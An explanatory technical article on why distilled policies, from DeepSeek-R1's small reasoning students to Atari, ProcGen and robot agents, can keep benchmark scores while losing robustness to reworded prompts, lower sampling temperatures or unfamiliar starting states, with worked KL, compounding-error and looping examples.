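# Why distilled policies can keep benchmark reward while losing robustness to changed prompts and rollout conditions

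## What distillation copies and what a benchmark score measures

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to save money, because a small model that behaves much like a large one is cheaper to run. It works on any system that picks actions, including game-playing agents.

In a prominent example from January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, along with a family of smaller students. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the students built on the open model family Qwen2.5 had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and learned from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1. DeepSeek reported that these students outperformed small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning (RL),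 in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs.

Developers usually judge such a student by its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. A student can match the reference model's score and still fail more often than that model when someone rewords the prompt, changes how randomly the student picks words, lowers the limit on answer length or interrupts its reasoning.

### Policies, rollouts and rewards

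In the puzzle Countdown, a model must combine a few given integers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals a target. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 8, 3, 2 and 1 with target 24. A solution is 8 × 3 × (2 − 1).

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word, a digit or a fragment of either. The state is the prompt plus the prefix, which is everything the model has written so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action in each state; for a language model, the action is the next token. A rollout is one complete run of the policy, from the prompt to the end of the answer. The rollout conditions are everything about a run except the task itself, including the randomness of sampling, the token budget, the starting state and any text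 that someone else inserts.

The reward is 1 if the final expression uses the numbers correctly and equals 24, and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses the same kind of check for mathematics, where a rule-based grader extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. This kind of reward depends only on the final answer, not on the steps before it. A rollout that goes straight to 8 × 3 × (2 − 1) earns 1, and so does one that first tries 8 × (3 + 1) − 2, gets 30, and starts over before reaching the same expression.

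### The distillation objective

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, write the quantity that distillation minimises in a form that covers most variants:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n}),\;\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

Let $\pi_S$ be the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. A policy $\rho$, called the rollout policy, generates an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ drawn from a collection $p$. At every prefix $y_{<n}$ of that answer, the divergence $D$ compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. The loss is the average of $D$ over prefixes and prompts.

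In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the answers ($\rho = \pi_T$). The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on those answers, which raises the student's probability for each token the teacher wrote and doesn't require the teacher's probabilities for other tokens. DeepSeek trained the R1 students this way. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them ($\rho = \pi_S$). *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) treats the two as ends of a scale, with a parameter for the fraction of training answers that the student writes.

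Off-policy and on-policy training differ in the guidance they provide after a student's mistake. Suppose the student wrongly begins its Countdown answer with 8 × (3 + 1). Off-policy training provides guidance for that prefix only if the teacher sometimes starts the same way, while on-policy training provides it whenever the student does. In *On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, a small Qwen3 model was given a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the model treated the question as plain arithmetic. The larger teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

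On-policy distillation has spread quickly, largely because of its benchmark results. Thinking Machines cites the Qwen team's scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The model scored 55.0% after off-policy distillation. Adding RL raised the score to 67.6%, while adding on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% with about a tenth of RL's computing time. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, finds versions of the method in the technical reports for Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

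The average over $\rho$ is the part of the formula that matters most for robustness. It gives zero weight to any prefix the rollout policy never reaches, so the loss can fall to zero without constraining the student's behaviour on those prefixes. In practice, a neural network carries over some behaviour from the prefixes it trained on to others, often sensibly, but the objective does not determine how. On-policy training covers the prefixes the student reaches during training, but a reworded prompt, or a sentence inserted into the reasoning that the student did not write, can still lead outside that set.

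### Forward and reverse KL

The usual choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. Forward KL takes its average under the teacher's probabilities, reverse KL under the student's:

$$\text{forward} = \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

In a simplified case, the first token of the Countdown answer can only be "8" or "3". The teacher generates each half the time, and the student generates "8" in 99% of rollouts. Forward KL is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61, and reverse KL is about 0.64. If the two distributions were swapped, forward KL would be about 0.64 and reverse KL about 1.61.

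| Case | Teacher ("8" / "3") | Student ("8" / "3") | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student has dropped an opening that the teacher uses | 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Student uses an opening that the teacher avoids | 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

Forward KL penalises the student for giving low probability to outputs the teacher produces, while reverse KL penalises it for producing outputs the teacher is unlikely to produce. The choice would hardly matter if the student could copy the teacher perfectly, since both would reach zero at the same place, but a small student usually cannot. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) describes reverse KL as letting a student of limited capacity concentrate on the teacher behaviours it can represent. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates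 the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. The forward fit stretches over both peaks and puts extra weight between them, where the teacher has little, while the reverse fit covers only one peak. In language models, Agarwal and colleagues found that output became less varied as they moved towards reverse KL, and that no direction was best on every task.

Many on-policy systems implement reverse KL by comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities only for the token the student wrote. As Song and Zheng explain, a penalty then lowers that token's probability without indicating which token should replace it. If the teacher prefers a continuation that the student almost never produces, the student gets little direct training signal towards it.

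The student in the first row of the table loses no reward by its narrowness. Opening with "8" works. The missing alternative could start to matter when something blocks the usual route, and a test that never blocks it gives no information about that. (Off-policy training usually goes with forward KL and on-policy training with reverse KL, but Piskorz and colleagues vary the two choices separately, in a controlled study that a later section takes up.)

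### What the headline score averages over

The headline score, meaning the average reward or accuracy on the standard benchmark, is an expectation too, over different things:

$$J(\pi;\,p,c) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{c}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The distribution $p$ now covers the benchmark's problems in the benchmark's wording. The policy $\pi^c$ is the model run under a sampling rule $c$, and $r$ is the reward. The best-known part of $c$ is the temperature, which divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities. Low temperatures favour the most likely token, and at zero the model always picks it, which is called greedy decoding.

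The nominal condition of a headline score is the prompt format and rollout conditions used to produce it. For the DeepSeek-R1 family, DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 and no system prompt (the standing instructions that usually precede a user's question), including for benchmarking. DeepSeek says the temperature range prevents endless repetition and incoherent output. For the Qwen-based students, *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists a temperature of 0.6, a limit of 32,000 tokens, and sampling only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A published accuracy for one of these students measures its performance under settings like these.

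Two policies can have equal benchmark scores and still behave differently. Suppose every problem depends on one token, where A leads to the right answer and B to a wrong one. One policy gives A a probability of 51%, and the other gives it 99%. Under greedy decoding, both always write A and score 100%. At temperature 1, they score 51% and 99%. Adding more problems to the greedy benchmark would not reveal this difference. Training and test conditions often differ in this way. For example, Agarwal and colleagues trained their students at temperature 1 and evaluated many of them greedily.

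The score also doesn't measure how closely a student copies its teacher. In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at whole student rollouts and found that the teacher sometimes gave a wrong solution a higher probability than the student did, or a correct solution a lower one. Removing those rollouts from the training batch raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 40.7% to 45.9%. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the teacher and the reward, an on-policy student can earn nearly the best reward available while its distribution over answers stays far from the teacher's.

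### Compounding error

The classic worry about imitation is that one mistake leads to more. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the effect of small errors can grow much faster than the length of the task.

Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, and the learner deviates from the expert with probability $e$ at each step, measured on the states that the expert visits. A deviation at step $t$ may put the learner in a state that no demonstration covered. In the worst case, it then errs at every remaining step, at a cost of about $T - t$. This can begin at any of the $T$ steps, so the expected extra cost is of order $eT^2$. With $T = 100$ and $e = 0.001$, the bound $eT^2$ allows an extra cost of 10, even though the learner makes the expert's choice 99.9% of the time in states that the expert visits.

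Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some tasks do reach this quadratic growth. They propose an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. It then runs the policy, records the states it reaches, asks the expert what it would have done in each, adds those answers to the data and retrains on all of it. These steps repeat, so the training data includes corrections for the learner's own mistakes. The bound on the extra loss becomes $ueT$, where $e$ is the error on the learner's own states and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound is of order $eT$. With the same numbers and $u = 1$,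 it is 0.1. If one wrong action is fatal, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again.

Theory does not imply that off-policy students must be fragile, even though on-policy distillation descends from DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reanalysed plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, which SFT also uses. It showed that the amount of data needed does not have to grow with the length of the task if the total reward of a run is bounded and the student can represent the expert. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not widen as the runs got longer.

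Zhang and colleagues ran the corresponding test on language models, using Countdown and two sets of mathematics problems. They trained a teacher by applying RL to a base model, then distilled it back into the same base model, which ensured that the student could represent the teacher's policy. SFT on the teacher's answers matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. Both kinds of student also stayed close to the teacher on Countdown problems outside the training distribution. When the training answers came from a source that the student could not represent, SFT fell well short and generalised much worse.

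The reassuring result can also fail when the teacher is noisy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a teacher that follows a good policy but takes a random wrong action some fraction of the time. Once that fraction exceeds roughly one over the number of steps, a student that learns only from the teacher's rollouts can match the good policy only with a number of rollouts that grows exponentially with the length of the task. A student that can query the same teacher on states the student itself reaches avoids this exponential growth. The paper also recommends choosing the student's actions during training the same way as in use, for example greedily, which standard on-policy distillation does not do.

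On-policy training can also fail. Liu and colleagues construct a two-step task with a good policy and a bad one. The good policy performs terribly in one state, which it almost never enters but the bad policy enters constantly. A learner that starts with the bad policy and compares both policies on the states it has visited so far will rate the good one lower and never switch. Giving less weight to states that a candidate policy would rarely reach by itself fixes this.

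Compounding error is therefore a plausible explanation when the teacher is noisy or far beyond what the student can represent, but a weak one when teacher and student started as the same model. The DeepSeek-R1 students seem to fit the first case, since they are small models from other families trained on a much stronger model's text.

### Leaving the path and getting back

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Let $s$ be the chance that a rollout leaves the familiar path, and $r$ the chance that it recovers after leaving (here $r$ is a probability, not the reward). If every rollout that stays on the path succeeds, the success rate is $1 - s(1 - r)$.

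A policy that strays in 10% of its rollouts and never recovers ($s = 0.1$, $r = 0$) succeeds 90% of the time, as does one that strays in 50% and recovers in 80% of those ($s = 0.5$, $r = 0.8$). Suppose a change in the prompt or the sampling raises $s$ to 0.6 for both.

| Policy | Recovery $r$ | Nominal $s$ | Nominal success | Changed $s$ | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no recovery | 0 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.6 | 40% |
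| Sloppy, good recovery | 0.8 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.6 | 88% |

The sloppy policy would still do better if the change raised $s$ equally for both policies. Here $s$ rises by 0.5 for the careful policy and only 0.1 for the sloppy one, but adding 0.1 to each would leave them at 80% and 88% success, respectively. Each percentage point added to $s$ lowers success by $1 - r$ percentage points, which is a full point for the careful policy and a fifth of a point for the sloppy one. The headline score depends on both $s$ and $r$, so it can't determine $r$ on its own. Measuring $r$ requires pushing the model off the path and observing what it does.

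Off-policy distillation might produce the careful policy. A strong teacher seldom errs on the training problems, so its answers may contain few recoveries from the errors a weaker student makes. Whether real students turn out this way has to be tested, and the answer differs from case to case.

### Robustness loss, and compared with what

Any model may score lower when conditions get harder, so a drop alone is weak evidence of lost robustness. Here, robustness loss means how much more a model's score drops from the nominal condition to a changed one than a comparison model's score does. In the illustration, the careful policy drops by 50 points and the sloppy one by 2, so the careful policy has a robustness loss of 48 points relative to the sloppy one. The result depends on the comparison model, and the studies in the following sections use different ones.

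Some studies compare the student with its teacher. This comparison suits a user who wants to know whether the cheaper student can replace the teacher, but it cannot show that distillation caused a loss of robustness. The student is usually smaller and often descends from a different base model, and a small model might be just as fragile without distillation.

Comparing the student with itself before distillation removes that problem, because size, architecture and starting weights are the same. If the student's score now falls further than it used to, the training run caused the change. But the run also involved new prompts, thousands of updates and a particular learning rate, so fine-tuning on the same problems without a teacher might have had the same effect. A low starting score also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because it leaves little room to fall. In the experiments of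 Gan and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 21% on AIME 2024 after standard on-policy distillation, but only 8% before it, so its score could have fallen by at most 8 points before distillation.

The remaining option is to compare the distilled student with one trained differently from the same base model, for instance by RL or by distillation with another rollout policy. If the prompts and amount of training also match, a larger fall in the distilled student is due to the training method. Such a match is hard to achieve. Piskorz and colleagues point out that the usual comparisons of SFT with RL change the objective, data source, density of feedback and optimisation all at once. In their own runs, students with similar accuracy had forgotten very different amounts, depending mostly on the learning rate.

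Comparing a distilled student with a perfectly matched RL student cannot show by itself that distillation reduced robustness. The distilled student would also be less robust than the RL student if RL had improved robustness over the base model and distillation had left it unchanged. To show that distillation caused a loss, a study must compare the distilled student with both its earlier version and a matched student that had the same training without distillation. The distilled student's performance must drop more than that of either one when prompts or rollout conditions change.

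## Game-playing agents tested from unfamiliar starting positions

Researchers first encountered the question of whether student models are fragile in work on video games, almost a decade before DeepSeek-R1. In 2015 a leading game-playing agent was the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the last few frames of an Atari game and outputs a Q-value for each possible move. A Q-value estimates the total future reward after that move, with later rewards counting for less. The agent normally plays the move with the highest Q-value.

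Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, copied DQN agents for ten Atari games into new networks. The teachers played all the training games, so this was off-policy distillation, where compounding error is the usual concern. The distillation still worked, and they remark that this contradicts a common belief that supervised learning cannot generalise to sequential tasks.

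### How the Atari students learned

The teacher, with its weights frozen, played 500 hours of a game for each student, less than half of what it had needed to learn the game. A memory held the latest ten hours of play, or 540,000 decisions. Each entry contained the frames on screen and the teacher's Q-values for all the available moves. After each hour of play, the student received 10,000 training updates on this memory.

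The teacher made a random move 5% of the time, which gave the data more variety. After a random move, the memory still recorded the teacher's own Q-values for the new state, so the student saw what the teacher does after a blunder without learning to copy the blunder. This may be part of why off-policy training worked so well here, but Rusu and colleagues report no run without the random moves.

Q-values were hard to copy because two moves often have nearly the same value, and the small difference determines which one the agent plays. A squared-error loss gives such differences little weight, and on Breakout it produced a student with 34% of the teacher's score. Training on the teacher's best move alone gave 78%. The most successful method converted the Q-values into probabilities at a temperature of 0.01, which magnifies small differences, then minimised forward KL, and its student reached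 95%.

The teacher had 1.7 million parameters. For the compression tests, Rusu and colleagues built students with about 428,000, 113,000 and 62,000 parameters (25%, 7% and 4% of the teacher's size).

### Starting where a human left off

Many Atari games are nearly deterministic, so the same moves from the same start lead to the same frames and score. An agent could do well by replaying a memorised sequence of moves, even if it played badly from every other position. Evaluators often made the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start, up to 30, but that produces only about 30 different openings.

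Rusu and colleagues used a harder test introduced by another group. It drew 100 random starting positions from the first 20% of professional players' sessions of each game. The agent played on from each position for up to 30 minutes, and points the human had already earned did not count. No student had trained on human play, so a sequence memorised from the usual opening would be of little use.

The table gives the scores from human starts for five of the ten games, with each student's score as a percentage of its teacher's.

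| Game | Teacher's score | Student at 25% of size | Student at 7% | Student at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 2,793 | 143% | 164% | 137% |
| Q*bert | 4,590 | 130% | 131% | 108% |
| Pong | 16.2 | 101% | 104% | 97% |
| Breakout | 304 | 106% | 98% | 79% |
| Space Invaders | 1,450 | 79% | 49% | 21% |
| Geometric mean, all ten games | | 108% | 102% | 84% |

On average, a student with a fifteenth of the teacher's parameters played as well as the teacher from human starts, which neither had chosen. This is strong evidence that these students had done more than memorise openings. The paper gives no scores from the usual start, so the result does not quite measure robustness loss. A student that matches its teacher from human starts could have lost robustness only if it beat the teacher from the usual start. The paper does not rule this out, but it seems unlikely across ten games.

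The Space Invaders result is harder to interpret. The smallest student kept a fifth of the teacher's score. It may have been too small to play well from any position, or it may have played well from the usual opening and badly elsewhere. Only a score from the usual opening could distinguish the two explanations.

Rusu and colleagues also made a more closely matched comparison of RL and distillation. They trained two networks with the same architecture on three games at once, one by RL and the other by distillation from three single-game teachers. From human starts, the RL network averaged 84% of the teachers' scores and the distilled network averaged 117%.

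### Letting the student choose the states

In *Distilling Policy Distillation*, Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) asked which policy should play during training. They generated 1,000 decision problems, each a 20-by-20 grid with randomly placed walls, rewards and end points. An agent starts in the centre and can move in four directions, and each move has a 1% chance of ending the run. The teachers learned by Q-learning, the algorithm DQN is based on.

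The student was a table with separate move probabilities for each square, so training on one square did not affect the others. Without the generalisation between states that a neural network provides, the effect of the training data is easy to see. In each problem, the teacher, the student or a uniformly random policy chose the moves, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the squares visited.

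Czarnecki and colleagues then measured the mismatch between student and teacher on states visited by the teacher, by the student, and by a random policy. Teacher-driven training gave the better match only on the teacher's states. Student-driven training did better on the student's states and on the random policy's, which include many squares that a competent agent rarely enters. An untrained student wanders over more of the grid than an almost deterministic teacher, which follows only a few paths. The advantage of student-driven training shrank as the teacher became more random.

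Training on uniformly random data matched the teacher best across the whole grid, but was very slow. Student-driven training recovered the teacher's full reward in about a third as many steps as teacher-driven training and about a tenth as many as training on random data.

These results fit the case for on-policy distillation, but matching the teacher closely is only useful where the teacher acts well. In another experiment, Czarnecki and colleagues corrupted the teacher's preferred move in 25% of the states. Students that copied this teacher everywhere scored 2 to 4 points, while a variant that copied it only where the teacher's expected reward was higher than the student's scored about 7. A teacher may also act badly in states it rarely reached in training, and those are the states where student-driven data improves the match. The grid study did not change the starting square or the rules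 of movement after training, so it supports a mechanism for robustness but does not test robustness directly.

### Students that generalise better than their teachers

By 2020 some researchers were using distillation to repair agents that generalised poorly. Their explanation starts with the fact that an RL agent's targets change during training. Early on, the agent sees only states near the start of a game, and it reaches new ones as it improves. The value of each state also changes, because it depends on how well the agent plays afterwards. The network also learns its value estimates partly from its own estimates for later states, which are poor at first. Distillation avoids these changes because the student copies a finished agent, so its targets are fixed.

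Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of moving targets with an image classifier. They tampered with the training data for the first 1,000 passes and then trained on the correct, complete data for another 1,500. Training error ended at or below 0.2% in every case, but error on new images did not recover:

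| Data during the first 1,000 passes | Error on new images |
|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 14.8% |
| Random labels, redrawn at every pass and gradually corrected | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels, gradually corrected | 19.2% |
| A small part of the data, gradually extended | 23.4% |

They then trained a fresh network only on the labels that the damaged network predicted for the training images. The new network was as accurate as one that had seen correct data throughout. Because the damaged network's labels were about 99.8% correct, the gain must have come from starting afresh. Igl and colleagues argue that a network tends to keep features it learned early if they are still somewhat useful, even when better ones exist. In their tests, mediocre early features did more lasting harm than nearly useless ones.

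For games, they built this into training by having a freshly initialised student periodically take over from the current agent and continue. They tested the method on six games from ProcGen, a benchmark in which a program generates the levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played levels they had never seen. Over 30 runs, the method had a higher average score on unseen levels than PPO, the standard RL algorithm they started from. In Climber, it raised the score on unseen levels without raising it on the training levels. However, these students also learned from rewards, and removing that part of the training lowered their scores.

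Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, distilled policies without using rewards. They trained PPO teachers on only ten levels of each ProcGen game, then trained new student networks to match the teachers' move probabilities on stored teacher rollouts. On unseen levels, the students did as well as their teachers or better, with clear gains in BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight. In a separate test on Atari games, when they added random noise to the screen, the distilled networks kept their original move more often than the teachers did.

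They trace the cause to early RL training, when the value targets jump sharply between neighbouring states. A network that fits these targets learns to treat each state separately, almost like a lookup table, and still does so to some extent later.

Moving targets probably don't fully explain the benefit of distilling into a newly initialized network. Igl and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers improved after distillation into an identical architecture, even though their training data never changed. The benefit also may not carry over to language models, because the student normally starts from a pretrained network.

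In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of the data used for distillation. In Four Rooms, a small maze game, their teacher scored 0.92 on the training layouts and 0.74 on unseen ones. They distilled it into networks of the same size, using either its own rollouts or one of two broader collections of states. With one of the broader collections, a single student scored 0.72 on unseen layouts, close to the teacher's 0.74. Ten students averaged together scored 0.92 on the training layouts and 0.84 on unseen ones, a drop of 0.08 compared with the teacher's 0.18. By the definition of robustness loss used here, distillation had made the policy more robust.

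The labels mattered as much as the states. Half of one of the broader collections came from the teacher and half from an explorer that earned no reward. Students trained to imitate all the recorded moves scored only 0.15 on unseen layouts, because they copied the explorer as well as the teacher. Distillation avoids this by training students on the teacher's preferences in the states the explorer reached, much as Rusu and colleagues did in states reached after random moves.

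Distilling from several teachers can also produce a student that avoids their individual errors. In *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning*, Guillet, Wilson and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a pendulum from 30 input numbers. Three described the pendulum's state, and the rest were copies, mixtures or noise. Some of the mixtures differed between versions of the task. Agents trained on a single version relied on these mixtures, but a student distilled from 12 such agents used only the three state inputs.

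Guillet and colleagues distilled 50 agents, each trained on one level of the ProcGen game CoinRun, into a single student. The student solved more than half of 100 unseen levels, although most of the single-level agents failed outside their own level. In BigFish and Jumper, the student solved almost no unseen levels. The researchers point out that running right and jumping is often enough to finish a CoinRun level, so the student may have found an easy rule that works across many CoinRun levels, while the other two games have no such rule.

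### Distilled robots

Robotics now routinely uses distillation, often because the teacher has information in simulation that a real robot lacks. In *SAC-Loco* (2025), a typical case, the teacher controls a simulated four-legged robot and receives the outside force on its body as an input, while the student must cope with the force using only the robot's internal sensors. The student performed slightly worse than its teacher, but training on the student's inputs without the teacher led to more failures and worse speed control. Some gap between student and teacher may be unavoidable. *To Distill or Decide* (2025) proves that when the environment is random, copying a teacher that sees hidden information can leave an error that a longer memory does not remove.

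*APEX* (2026) reports even smaller differences for a humanoid robot that climbs onto and off high platforms. One student learned from four specialised teachers, and its success rates in simulation were between 98.6% and 100%, at most 0.9 percentage points below theirs. But the test varied conditions only within the ranges used in training, so the results don't establish how well the student performs outside them.

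*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) uses training to address the risk that a robot playing air hockey will meet unfamiliar states. The students go through one round of DAgger, with 20,000 episodes played by the teacher and 20,000 played by the students.

Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) changed the starting states in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, though their robot-arm policies imitated demonstrations of a task rather than a teacher model. On five simulated tasks, a policy fine-tuned on a single demonstration succeeded in 39% of runs from the usual positions and in none when two objects swapped places.

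RL did not protect against the swap either. A version also trained with RL succeeded in 89% of runs from the usual positions and in none after the swap. Kowshik and colleagues explain that a new placement can require handling the objects differently, which is hard to infer from one demonstration and training around it. RL with a gradually widened range of starting positions did help when the objects were only shifted. It brought the policy to most of the performance of one trained on 50 demonstrations, even under large shifts.

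Weltevrede and colleagues show most clearly that training data coverage matters. They used a simulated robot arm that must reach a target and whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around it. They distilled students on data from two, four or eight evenly spaced shoulder positions, then tested them from positions all around the circle.

| Shoulder positions in training | Score from those positions | Score in the test |
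|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

The three students have practically identical training scores, but from new starting positions one loses two thirds of its score while another loses almost nothing. All three went through the same kind of distillation, so distillation does not in itself make a policy fragile. The range of states in the training data can determine whether a student copes with a new start.

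## Reasoning models that loop when the sampling temperature is lowered

Lowering the sampling temperature makes the model pick its most likely token more often, while the problem and the starting point stay the same. Some developers prefer low temperatures because the output varies less from run to run. But at low temperatures, many reasoning models, including the students distilled from DeepSeek-R1, repeat the same passage until they run out of tokens.

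### How often students and teachers loop

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), with a limit of 30,000 tokens per answer. An answer counted as looping if it repeated some sequence of 30 tokens so that the sequence appeared at least 20 times. This definition is deliberately strict. Nearly all the additional answers caught by a looser one, 10 tokens appearing 10 times, were false alarms, such as a calculation that kept using the same expression.

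All nine models looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose. The table gives the results under greedy decoding for six of them, including the OpenThinker3 models, which were distilled from the Qwen team's QwQ-32B.

| Model | Teacher | Greedy answers that loop |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | none (trained with RL) | 4% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
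| R1 student, 32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1 student, 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1 student, 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |

Only the OpenThinker3 rows compare students with their teacher. Pipis and colleagues did not test R1 itself, so the R1 rows compare students of different sizes.

Pipis and colleagues' main inference from the gap between 30% and 4% is that the extra loops must come from errors in what the student learned. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher at every temperature. The pattern across problems fits this inference. They ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared how often the model looped under greedy decoding on the 20 easiest and the 20 hardest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 13% of its answers to the easy problems and 51% of its answers to the hard ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of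 198 difficult science questions, larger models also looped less, and students looped more than their teacher.

Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often reached the answer and then got stuck repeating text that introduced it, which happens more often on problems they can solve.

### What a score at the recommended temperature hides

Loops lower the headline score only if they prevent correct answers, which they often do in the R1 students. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports AIME 2024 accuracy for three of these students at two temperatures. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) does the same for the smallest student on m300, a set of mathematics problems.

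| R1 student | Test | Greedy | Sampled | Sampling temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 0.7 |
| 14B | AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0.7 |
| 32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 70.0% | 0.7 |
| 1.5B | m300 | 61.7% | 73.3% | 0.6 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gaps in the first three rows amount to three, zero and six problems, which is too noisy to show which model size is affected most. The decoding setting can still change how models rank, since the 32B student scores higher than the 14B student at temperature 0.7 but lower under greedy decoding.

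Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) provide a larger sample in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*. They gave the 1.5B student further RL in several ways, all at temperature 0.7, and tested the results on six mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy differed by 12 to 18 points between greedy decoding and temperature 0.6. The additional RL did not close this gap.

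A user who sets the temperature to 0 instead of following DeepSeek's recommended range of 0.5 to 0.7 therefore gets a noticeably weaker model, and can't tell this from the published score.

### Why an easy repeating step can beat a likelier correct one

It is surprising that greedy decoding causes loops. If the teacher usually makes progress, then progress is its most likely action, and a student that roughly copied the teacher would make progress most reliably at temperature 0. Pipis and colleagues explain why loops still occur with a small result, Proposition 3.1.

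Suppose training contains $n$ kinds of situation, all equally common. In each one, the teacher takes the step that is correct there with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$ it takes an easy step that is the same everywhere, such as restating the question. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use one set of probabilities for all of them: $q_0$ for the easy step and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ for the hard ones. Its average SFT loss is

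$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i .$$

Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the loss is lowest at $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$, which are the frequencies of the steps across the whole training set. The easy step gets the full probability $p$ because it looks the same in every situation, while the remaining $1-p$ is split evenly among the $n$ hard steps.

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the teacher takes the correct step with probability 0.7 and repeats itself with probability 0.3. The student splits the 0.7 evenly among the five hard steps, so each gets 0.14, while the repeating step still gets 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore picks the repeating step, and picks it again if the student returns to the same decision and nothing relevant has changed. Three hard steps would be enough to cause this, since each would get only 0.23.

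Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At $T = 0.5$ the power is 2, so the repeating step gets 0.09 and each of the five hard steps gets 0.0196 before rescaling. The chance of repeating is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 5 × 0.0196), or about 0.48.

| Temperature | Teacher repeats | Student repeats | Student takes the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
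| 1 | 30% | 30% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 48% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 90% | 2% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the sampling temperature makes the teacher more likely to choose the correct step but the student more likely to choose the wrong one. At temperature 1, the two models repeat themselves equally often, so counting repeats at that setting would not reveal any difference between them.

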